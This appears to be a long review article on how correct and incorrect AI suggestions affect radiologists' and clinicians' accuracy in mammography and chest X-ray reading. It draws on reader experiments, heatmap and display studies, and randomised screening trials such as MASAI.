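*Automation bias in action*, a British eye-tracking study published by Taib, Partridge and colleagues in July 2026, added a comparison with unaided reading. Ten readers from the national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then read them again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI system. Lunit marked any region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked harmless tissue in another 14. These were real AI errors, but they were far more common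 than they would be in routine screening.

According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity for the cancers the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it (p = 0.002). The same readers read the same images both times, so differences in case difficulty or reader skill can't explain the 32-point drop.

The order of the readings might explain part of it, though, because every reader worked without AI first. On the normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39% (p = 0.004), so readers recalled fewer of these women even though the marks should have made them more suspicious. If readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second session, that could have lowered recalls in both groups of cases. Recalls fell by 18 points on the normal cases and 32 points on the cancers the AI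 had not marked, which would leave about 14 points attributable to the missing marks, though this is only a rough subtraction of medians.

Another possibility is that the false marks reassured readers. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something on it for recall without AI, but only two did with AI. A score of 10% may reassure a reader who was already worried. Without AI, the readers had recalled about 79% of the normal cases that the AI wrongly marked, so even a "false-positive" output could indicate less suspicion than they already had.

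This may be why the result differs from earlier work on plain marks. *The message matters* (2024), a paper on how the wording of CAD advice affects cancer detection, summarises experiments in which false marks led to more unnecessary recalls. A mark without a score can only suggest that something is wrong. Adding a low score to a mark could therefore reduce false alarms, but it might also reassure readers about a real cancer.

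The eye-tracking results are consistent with readers searching less carefully when the AI had missed a cancer. On those cases, they fixed their gaze on particular areas 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Each fixation lasted an average of 0.54 seconds with AI, compared with 0.56 seconds without it. These differences are small, and familiarity with the images could also have produced them.

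### Residents

Two studies from 2026 looked at doctors still training in radiology. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) used 15 fictional cases that ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote and two radiologists checked. To control for case difficulty, they made two versions of each case, one with a plausible AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a planted error that differed by 33 to 80 percentage points. They randomly gave each of 20 residents one of two sets of cases, so that nobody saw both versions of the same case.

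| Residents | Decision | Correct with right estimate | Correct with wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage (10) | BI-RADS group | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage (10) | Next step for the patient | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced (10) | BI-RADS group | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced (10) | Next step for the patient | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The largest gap was in malignant cases. Early-stage residents chose the correct next step in 92% of these cases when the AI estimate was right and 48% when it was wrong, which corresponds to 23 and 12 of 25 answers. The cases were the same, so difficulty doesn't explain this gap, though it might explain the one in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. But this experiment also had no arm without AI, so the 44-point gap combines the help from right estimates with the harm from wrong ones.

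The researchers counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This overstates the AI's influence, because some residents would have made the same mistake without it. Early-stage residents put only 44% of malignant cases in the correct BI-RADS group even when the AI's suggestion was right.

The residents also worked from written descriptions of the findings rather than mammograms. An advanced resident who knows what a described lump implies can quite easily reject a low risk estimate. With a real mammogram, she first has to notice the lump, and a missing AI mark could make her less likely to do so. This might explain why advanced residents resisted wrong estimates while the much more experienced British readers seemed to miss more cancers when the AI failed to mark them. But the two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible guess.

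The other study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, used real mammograms and real errors from a commercial AI system, BreastView. Ten residents with 3 to 12 months of breast imaging experience rated 223 breasts, then reviewed their ratings four weeks later with the AI output on the screen. They changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%), raising it in 125 and lowering it in 91. They showed no clear tendency to raise categories more often than lower them, after allowing for repeated readings by the same people and of the same breasts (p = 0.40).

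The residents moved closer to the expert consensus. Of the breasts that two experts had placed in category 4 or 5, the residents put 72.0% in those categories before seeing the AI output and 82.3% afterwards. Some of this gain may have come from looking at the images a second time, while seeing their earlier ratings probably discouraged other changes. The standard was expert opinion, not biopsy, so the gain doesn't establish that the residents would have found more cancers.

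Wrong advice can be harmful even when the overall rate of changes is low. The 9.7% rate includes readings where the AI agreed with the resident and so gave no reason to change anything. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a study from Milan that tested whether radiologists changed their decisions after receiving deliberately wrong AI advice. They followed it in around one third of cases. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study gave up only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. The planted advice may have been more persuasive than the veterinary system's real output, or the Milan radiologists may have been less sure of their first answers.

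## How do wrong AI suggestions affect people reading chest X-rays?

Several chest X-ray experiments include readings made without AI, which Dratsch and colleagues don't report for mammography. In the largest of these experiments, clinicians' accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI. Researchers have tried to reduce such losses by changing how the AI output appears on screen, with little clear success so far.

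### Does it matter whether the advice comes from an AI?

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short clinical history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the suggestions came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received accurate advice on six X-rays and deliberately wrong advice on the other two.

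The researchers randomly chose which two X-rays came with wrong advice for each participant, so every X-ray appeared with accurate advice for some people and wrong advice for others. The difficulty of the images therefore can't explain why participants were less accurate with wrong advice. The gap was about 40 percentage points for radiologists and 38 for the other physicians. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the right diagnosis on both X-rays that came with wrong advice and another 28% on neither, which implies an accuracy of about 50% with wrong advice. Adding the 40-point gap gives about 90% with accurate advice.

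Without an unaided arm, we can't tell how much of the 40 points is harm from wrong advice and how much is help from accurate advice. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues has the same problem. Gaube and colleagues argue that it is fairer to compare two sources of advice, because checking somebody else's diagnosis is a different task from making one from scratch. That is a good reason to compare the AI label with the human label, but the comparison doesn't measure the harm from wrong advice.

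Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group (p = 0.18 for radiologists and 0.08 for the others). Yet the radiologists rated the same advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it (p = 0.001). Asking radiologists whether they trust an AI system may therefore reveal little about how far they follow it. Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces*, found that the way an AI displayed its output affected how well radiologists detected lung nodules, but the displays they preferred weren't necessarily the ones that helped them most.

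Gaube and colleagues call the participants who were wrong on both X-rays with wrong advice "susceptible", and conclude that physicians vary widely in how susceptible they are. The data give little support for that conclusion. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting wrong advice, about 25% would resist it both times and 25% neither time, which is close to the 28% and 28% observed. The figures for the other physicians are also close to what chance would produce. This may be why none of the traits the researchers measured predicted who was susceptible.

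Results differed more clearly between X-rays. Wrong advice was especially damaging on two X-rays that required readers to check behind the heart and at the top of the lungs, where radiologists often miss abnormalities. On another, most participants did fairly well whatever the advice.

### A biased model compared with no AI

The clearest estimate of harm comes from a study of clinicians who aren't radiologists, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). The study gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely each of three conditions was to be the cause: pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term damage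 that narrows the airways).

The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then assessed six patients with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the AI. The table shows the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

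| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Participants read X-rays without AI advice first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with this baseline. They don't easily explain the 14-point gap between the two models, because both models came after the baseline.

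These figures only approximate the effects of right and wrong AI predictions, because the standard model presumably made some mistakes and the biased one may have been right about some of the three diagnoses. The effects of purely right and purely wrong predictions could therefore be larger than those in the table.

A real model might work well for most patients and behave like the biased one for the rest. Based on the figures without heatmaps, its average benefit would disappear if it were biased for more than about 20% of patients (2.9 / 14.2). One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and on many hospital wards more than a fifth of patients are that old.

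### Why heatmaps didn't repair the harm

The heatmaps for the biased models gave clinicians a fair chance to dismiss the models' predictions, because they showed that the models had relied on irrelevant features. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) describes an X-ray on which the heatmap highlighted signs of old age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient didn't have.

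To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the coloured areas were outside the lungs, realise that pneumonia wouldn't show up there, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. The heatmap showed which areas the model had used, but not that the model was estimating the patient's age. Jabbour similarly told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

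The experiment leaves open whether heatmaps reduce the harm from biased models. With those models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so heatmaps might have made matters slightly worse or undone more than half of the harm. Radiologists might also have used the heatmaps more effectively, because they know better where each disease appears.

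### Wrong advice on the record

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, measured the harm wrong AI results cause among radiologists and tested whether it depends on what happens to the AI result afterwards. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They read the set four times, at least a month apart.

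The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they believed they were testing different AI programs, but the researchers had made up the results, labelling each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal". They deliberately mislabelled 12 of the 90 X-rays, four that showed cancer and eight that did not. In one of these three sessions, the radiologists were told that the AI results would be deleted, and in the other two that they would be kept. In the last session, a box also marked the suspicious area on each X-ray labelled "abnormal". The analysis left out one radiologist who had seen through the cover story.

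| Session | Cancers missed when the AI label was "normal" | Unneeded CT scans when the AI label was "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The same radiologists read the same images each time, so neither skill nor difficulty explains the increases. The unaided session always came first, as in the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, but a general change in caution can't explain why both missed cancers and unneeded scans increased. Becoming readier to order scans would have reduced missed cancers, and becoming less ready would have reduced unneeded scans. When the labels were right, the radiologists were more accurate in all three AI sessions than without AI.

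The evidence that keeping the AI result on record leads to more errors is much weaker. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when the disagreement is on record, because agreeing seems legally safer. They found a significant difference for unneeded scans (86.0% against 80.5%, p = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (p = 0.13). With five radiologists and eight X-rays, the 5.5-point difference is only about two of 40 readings. The radiologists also knew that nobody could sue them over these patients.

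Boxes seemed to reduce missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04), a difference of two or three readings out of 20. This is surprising because the AI had labelled these cancers "normal", so they had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, so the radiologists might have improved anyway because they were reading the same images for the fourth time.

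The advice probably had more influence because the experimenter read each AI result aloud over a video call and the radiologists had no clinical history that could have given them a reason to disagree.

### Do people follow a more accurate AI more often?

*Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) compared two AI models of different accuracy. Twenty chest radiologists and ten residents first read 120 X-rays unaided, half of them from patients with lung cancer. The researchers then divided the readers into two groups that had performed equally well. Both groups read the X-rays again, one with the more accurate model and the other with the less accurate one. Nobody told the readers there were two models. One of the researchers worked for Lunit, a company that sells AI for chest X-rays.

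The readers' AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.82 with the more accurate model and stayed at 0.75 with the less accurate one. Both groups looked at the same images a second time, so the second look alone is unlikely to explain why only one group improved.

Readers with the more accurate model changed their original reading to follow the AI in 67% of cases (224 of 334), compared with 59% (229 of 386) for those with the less accurate model. The totals presumably count only cases where the AI had disagreed with the reader. Readers with the more accurate model may have noticed that it was often right, or its suggestions may have pointed to things they could see once they looked. Readers' characteristics didn't predict how accurate they were with AI. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, however, radiologists with more years of experience made more accurate diagnoses, although experience didn't predict who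 was susceptible to wrong advice.

Both percentages are far higher than the roughly 5% among the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study. This may be because those radiologists were revising an answer they had just recorded, while Lee's readers read the X-rays again from scratch in a new session. Some of Lee's readers would also have changed their answers on a second reading without AI.

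A more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, but each mistake may do more harm if readers have learned to follow the AI. Lee and colleagues report AUCs that combine right and wrong suggestions, so their results show only that the benefit of fewer mistakes outweighed any increase in the harm from each one.

### Can a better display help readers reject wrong advice?

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) expected heatmaps to make people more willing to accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. They asked 113 US radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. About half, chosen at random, saw only an AI score from 0 to 100, and the others saw the same score with a heatmap. The AI made its errors itself; the researchers did not insert them.

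| Radiologists' response | Score alone | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct prediction | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Rejected a wrong prediction | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Only the first expectation held. Radiologists who saw heatmaps followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, although chance may explain some of the difference when it was wrong. Heatmaps still helped on average because the AI was usually right. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without. With every error counted equally, the break-even formula and the figures in the table imply that heatmaps would help overall if the AI were right in more than about 42% of cases.

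The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. Both groups detected 90.4% of the lesions, far more than the 71.4% the AI detected alone. Given those figures, specificity must have risen from about 68% to 77%. The heatmaps seem to have led radiologists to correctly clear more patients who had no lesions.

Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with factory workers checking electronic products for defects, and heatmaps did help them reject wrong predictions (96.9% with heatmaps, 86.4% without). The workers could easily check whether a coloured area contained a defect by comparing it with a picture of a faultless product. A radiologist looking at a coloured patch of lung has no such picture of the same patient, and the lesion may be faint. Heatmaps may therefore protect against AI errors only when the user can easily check the areas they highlight.

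Boxes around the suspicious area may have a similar effect. In 2022, 220 US physicians, most of them radiologists in training or in practice, received simulated AI advice on eight chest X-rays. When the advice was right, those who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who instead saw a typical example of the suggested disease. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also settled on the AI's answer faster, whether it was right or wrong. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so these figures don't show how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy.

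Example images might work better if they helped physicians check the AI's answer. Solomon and colleagues tested this by showing four X-rays that other physicians had given the diagnosis the AI suggested for the patient. If the AI was wrong, a physician might notice that the patient's X-ray didn't resemble the examples. The table gives physicians' accuracy with each display, including the earlier results with no AI and with the AI's diagnosis alone.

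| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

Adding the examples to the diagnosis raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was right and did not change it when the AI was wrong. Each percentage has a standard error of 6 or 7 points, so the 5-point gain could easily be chance. Solomon and colleagues report an "overall accuracy" of 70% with the examples, but that figure covers only the images the AI got right. Across all the images, a third of which the AI got wrong, accuracy was about 55% with the examples, 52% with the diagnosis alone and 38% without AI.

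Research on other scans also suggests that heatmaps help readers little beyond the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the second gain wasn't statistically significant.

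### Advice from generative models

Newer systems can explain their answers in words. A written explanation may be easier to check than a heatmap, but it may also be more convincing when it is wrong. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, a 2026 review, warns that plausible explanations can worsen automation bias.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to work on radiology cases either without advice or with a language model's advice in one of three forms: a standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade summary of the experiment, physicians did best with step-by-step reasoning. The list made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions, even though doctors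 are used to thinking in such lists. Each group had only 23 to 30 physicians, so the ranking of the formats needs confirmation.

In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a model that writes out its reasoning about a chest X-ray and can turn it into a structured report for a radiologist to edit. They report that seeing the full reasoning made expert radiologists more confident, helped them check for errors and reduced the time they took to finish a report.

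In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, physicians were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so their doubt was a useful sign of error. Radiologists may lose that sign if an AI's written reasoning makes them more confident even when it is wrong. Researchers could test this by planting errors in some AI drafts and comparing the finished reports with ones that radiologists write alone.

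### Comparing the experiments

The estimates of harm range from almost none to about 35 points, partly because the experiments measure different things. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, radiologists answered one yes-or-no question after receiving an unqualified "normal" or "abnormal" from the AI. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians judged three diagnoses and had symptoms and laboratory results that could contradict the AI. The physicians in Solomon and colleagues' experiment were wrong so often without AI that bad advice could hardly lower their accuracy. Most of these experiments also didn't vary how certain the AI appeared, which mattered in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, where middling probabilities did harm.

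The effects in the table are changes in accuracy from unaided reading, in percentage points. Cells are empty where there were no unaided readings or where the results combine right and wrong advice.

| Study | Readers | Cases | Unaided arm | AI-right effect | AI-wrong effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 265 physicians | 8 | No | | |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians | 2 without AI, 6 with AI | Yes | +2.9 to +4.4 (standard model) | −11.3 to −9.1 (biased model) |
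| Bernstein and colleagues | 5 radiologists | 90 | Yes | Positive | −30 to −18 (cancers); −35 to −29 (no cancer) |
| Lee and colleagues | 30 radiologists and residents | 120 | Yes | | |
| Senoner and colleagues | 113 radiologists | 50 | No | | |
| Solomon and colleagues | 69 physicians | 24, of which each read 12 | Yes | +19 to +24 | +1 to +3 |

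## What do randomised trials of AI reading support in patient care show?

Reader studies can't show whether AI support leads to better care, so some researchers have randomised patients instead. The largest completed trial is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which ran in the Swedish breast screening programme. Radiologists with AI support found more cancers while doing little more than half the reading work, with no clear rise in false alarms. But the trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the AI's advice influenced their decisions.

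### How MASAI worked

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports on a trial at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening, and 172 opted out of the trial. Most of the women were aged 40 to 74 and attended every 18 months to two years. After staff took the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported or standard screening. The women and the staff who took the images didn't know the assignment, but the radiologists did.

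In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The second could see the first's assessment, as is normal in that region. In the AI group, the commercial system Transpara (version 1.7.0) gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it and what they saw.

| AI score | Readers | What the readers saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score |
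| 8–9 | One | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
| Top 1% (about 9.8 and above) | Two | As above, with a flag and an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

The score was visible from the start, in the list of cases and beside the image. The marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had looked through the images and switched the marks on. In both groups, a radiologist who was unsure could send the case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

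The same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both groups. Before each session they rolled a die, and they read control mammograms if it landed on 1, 2 or 3. Differences in the radiologists' skill are therefore unlikely to explain the results, although one of the 16 could not read alone in the AI group because that required more than two years of experience.

### What it found

The detection and workload figures below come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Those for interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The trial randomised 105,934 women, and the analysis excluded 19 of them. Brackets show 95% confidence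 intervals. The researchers did not plant any errors in the AI's output.

| Outcome | AI-supported (53,043 women) | Standard (52,872 women) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) | Ratio 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | Ratio 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | p = 0.031 |
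| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | p = 0.88 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% (2.0–2.2) | 1.9% (1.8–2.1) | Ratio 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because a screening method that misses more cancers should leave more to surface later. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. They narrowly met this criterion, as the upper end of the confidence interval was an increase of 18%.

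The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. There were 82 with AI and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* carries the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. A rough confidence interval for the ratio of 43 to 59 runs from about 0.5 to 1.1, so even the largest of these differences could be due to chance.

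The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but its meaning is less obvious. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

AI-supported: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Standard: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4% (338/431). So about 4.6 points of the 6.7-point difference in sensitivity come from finding more cancers at screening, and only about 2 from having fewer interval cancers.

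The AI group had 420 cancers in total and the control group 355. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. Chance may account for part of the gap, but the rest must be cancers that would have stayed undetected beyond the follow-up period without AI. Some of these would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which leads to needless treatment. Detecting either kind raises the measured sensitivity.

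Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 extra cancers found at screening were invasive, and that most of these were small and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ (not yet growing into surrounding tissue), and none of the increase was in the lowest-grade ductal type, which is the most likely to be harmless. An expert panel writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) interprets the extra detection as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That may be right, but the largest increase among the invasive cancers was in the lowest grade (100 against 67), which tends to grow slowly. As Sánchez points out, neither overdiagnosis nor death from breast cancer was an endpoint of the trial. The next screening round should help clarify whether AI brought diagnoses forward, because if it did, the AI group should then have fewer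 cancers left to find.

The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that the researchers acknowledge further limits. They used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

### Why this isn't the effect of advice on a reader

The experiments on single readers varied only what was on the screen. But in MASAI, about 92% of the mammograms in the AI group also had one reader instead of two. Readers were given an instruction about the top 1% and knew which kind of list they were working through. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, about one in 14 with a score of 10 turned out to have cancer, compared with one in 1,000 with lower scores.

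Lång and colleagues wanted readers to respond to that difference, and they describe the design as a way to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". Radiologists should recall fewer healthy women when they know that cancer is very unlikely, and miss fewer cancers when they know that it is fairly likely. Other researchers hide the AI output to prevent this influence, but in MASAI the influence was part of the intervention being tested.

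The information from the AI probably contributed to the extra detection. Removing the second reader can't plausibly have increased detection, since an earlier meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite found that double reading detects about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Something else more than made up for that loss. It could have been the scores, the marks, the instruction to recall or the sorting of cases into lists, but the trial's design doesn't let us separate their effects.

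The trial also can't show how often radiologists followed the AI against their own judgment. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1%, despite the instruction, so they didn't accept every warning. But they might have recalled the same women without the AI. The researchers can't check this against similar women in the control group because they never ran the AI on those mammograms.

For the same reason, nobody can yet calculate an AI-right or AI-wrong effect from MASAI. The researchers plan to store the mammograms to test updated software. If they also ran the original version on the control images, they could compare women with the same score in both groups and see at which scores the extra cancers were found. That comparison would still not separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the number of readers.

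Separating the two would take a trial with four groups, in which the AI scores every mammogram.

| | Readers don't see the AI output | Readers see the AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers for every mammogram | A | B |
| The AI score decides between one and two readers | C | D |

MASAI compared D with something close to A. Comparing B with A would show the effect of advice when everyone has two readers, and comparing D with C would show its effect when the AI also allocates the readers. Comparing C with A would show the effect of allocation alone. Radiologists in group C would have to read from a single mixed list, because a separate list for high scores would reveal the AI's assessment.

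A trial with four groups would need more women than one with two, at least for an outcome as rare as interval cancer. A cheaper trial could keep MASAI's procedure and randomise only whether the marks appear, with recalls and detected cancers as the outcome. A much larger trial has since begun in England. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), and will run at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's report of the same name (2026). A trial of that size could compare several ways of using AI if it assigned women to them at random.

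### Other evidence from breast screening

Most other large studies in screening programmes weren't randomised. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) summarises two of them. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while recalls hardly changed. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI-assisted screening, and the share of women with a false alarm fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. The Danish study compared periods before and after the programme adopted AI, so other changes over time could have contributed. The results of both studies are in the same direction as MASAI's and give it some support, but they also describe whole workflows.

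In another group of studies, radiologists read without seeing the AI results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes one of these, the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which a high AI score could send a case to the consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it. Hernström and colleagues compare MASAI with this study of 55,581 women and a Hungarian one of 15,953. In both, a single reader plus AI found 4–5% more cancers than two readers without AI, far below the 29% increase in MASAI. They suggest that MASAI may have gained more because its radiologists saw the AI results while reading. Different software could also explain the gap, and the confidence interval for MASAI's increase extends down to 9%.

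In South Korea, Chang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring the effect of advice alone in patient care. Radiologists in their AI-STREAM study read the mammograms of 24,543 women, first without and then with Lunit's commercial AI. They detected 123 cancers without it and 140 with it, an increase of about 14%, with almost no change in recalls. Each mammogram had one reader in both conditions, so the number of readers can't explain the increase. A second look at the images might explain some of it, as in any study where readers first answer without AI.

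*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a meta-analysis of 13 studies with 1.03 million screening examinations, found no difference in detection between AI-supported and standard double reading (ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). For workflows like MASAI's, in which AI determines who gets more attention, the ratio was 1.02 (0.98 to 1.07). This appears to contradict MASAI, but the meta-analysis includes retrospective studies, which often use decisions radiologists made years ago without AI to calculate what would have happened if AI had replaced a reader or sorted the cases. These calculations can't include changes in how radiologists read once they know the AI's score, and such changes may account for much of MASAI's gain.

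Human decisions can also cancel out a gain. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) reports a study of 50,000 women from two British screening centres, in which an AI replaced the second reader. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, 22 human readers re-examined the cases and made the final decisions. They rejected many of the AI's false alarms, but also overruled it on some women whose cancers were found later, between screenings or at the next round.

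ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial, tests the value of an extra MRI scan for women selected by an AI, not the effect of AI on radiologists. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that the AI selected women whose mammograms had been read as normal but had scores in the top 6.9%. The trial then randomised whether these women were offered the scan.

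### Randomised trials with chest X-rays

The chest X-ray trials are smaller than MASAI, but two of them isolate the effect of AI advice much better because X-rays in both groups had the same kind of reading, with AI in one group and without it in the other.

Nam and colleagues (2023) randomised 10,476 people who had a chest X-ray at a health check in South Korea. With Lunit's commercial AI, radiologists detected lung nodules that needed further action in 31 of 5,238 people (0.59%), compared with 13 of 5,238 (0.25%) without it (odds ratio 2.4, 95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.7). A similar share of referrals proved unnecessary in each group.

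Nodules that nobody reported mostly remained unknown, because few of those patients would have had a CT scan. Sensitivity therefore can't be estimated, but the two groups can still be compared, because randomisation should have given both about the same number of nodules to find.

Hwang and colleagues (2023) found no benefit in a South Korean emergency department. They randomised 3,576 patients with acute respiratory symptoms to have their X-rays read by trainee radiologists with or without a commercial AI system. Sensitivity for acute chest disease was 66.0% with AI and 67.2% without it, and the false-positive rates were 18.5% and 19.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity, estimated from the number of patients, is about −7 to +5 percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely.

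The two trials differ in the readers' experience and in the patients, but the difference in task may matter most. A small nodule in a healthy person is rare and easy to overlook, so a mark pointing it out can help even a good radiologist. Emergency patients have many possible diseases, some of which hardly show on an X-ray, and the reader already knows that something is wrong. An AI trained to spot visible abnormalities is less useful for these patients. This explanation fits the results, but neither trial tested it.

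The third trial tested AI-drafted reports instead of marks or scores. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, studied Janus-Pro-CXR, a small language-and-image model that writes a complete chest X-ray report. They randomised six junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals, three to edit the AI's drafts and three to write reports without AI. One radiologist from each group reported on each of 297 patients, and a senior radiologist revised the reports before the patient received a result. Both groups could read the patient's history, and the researchers included key parts of it in the AI's prompt. The errors in the drafts were made by the model, not planted by the researchers.

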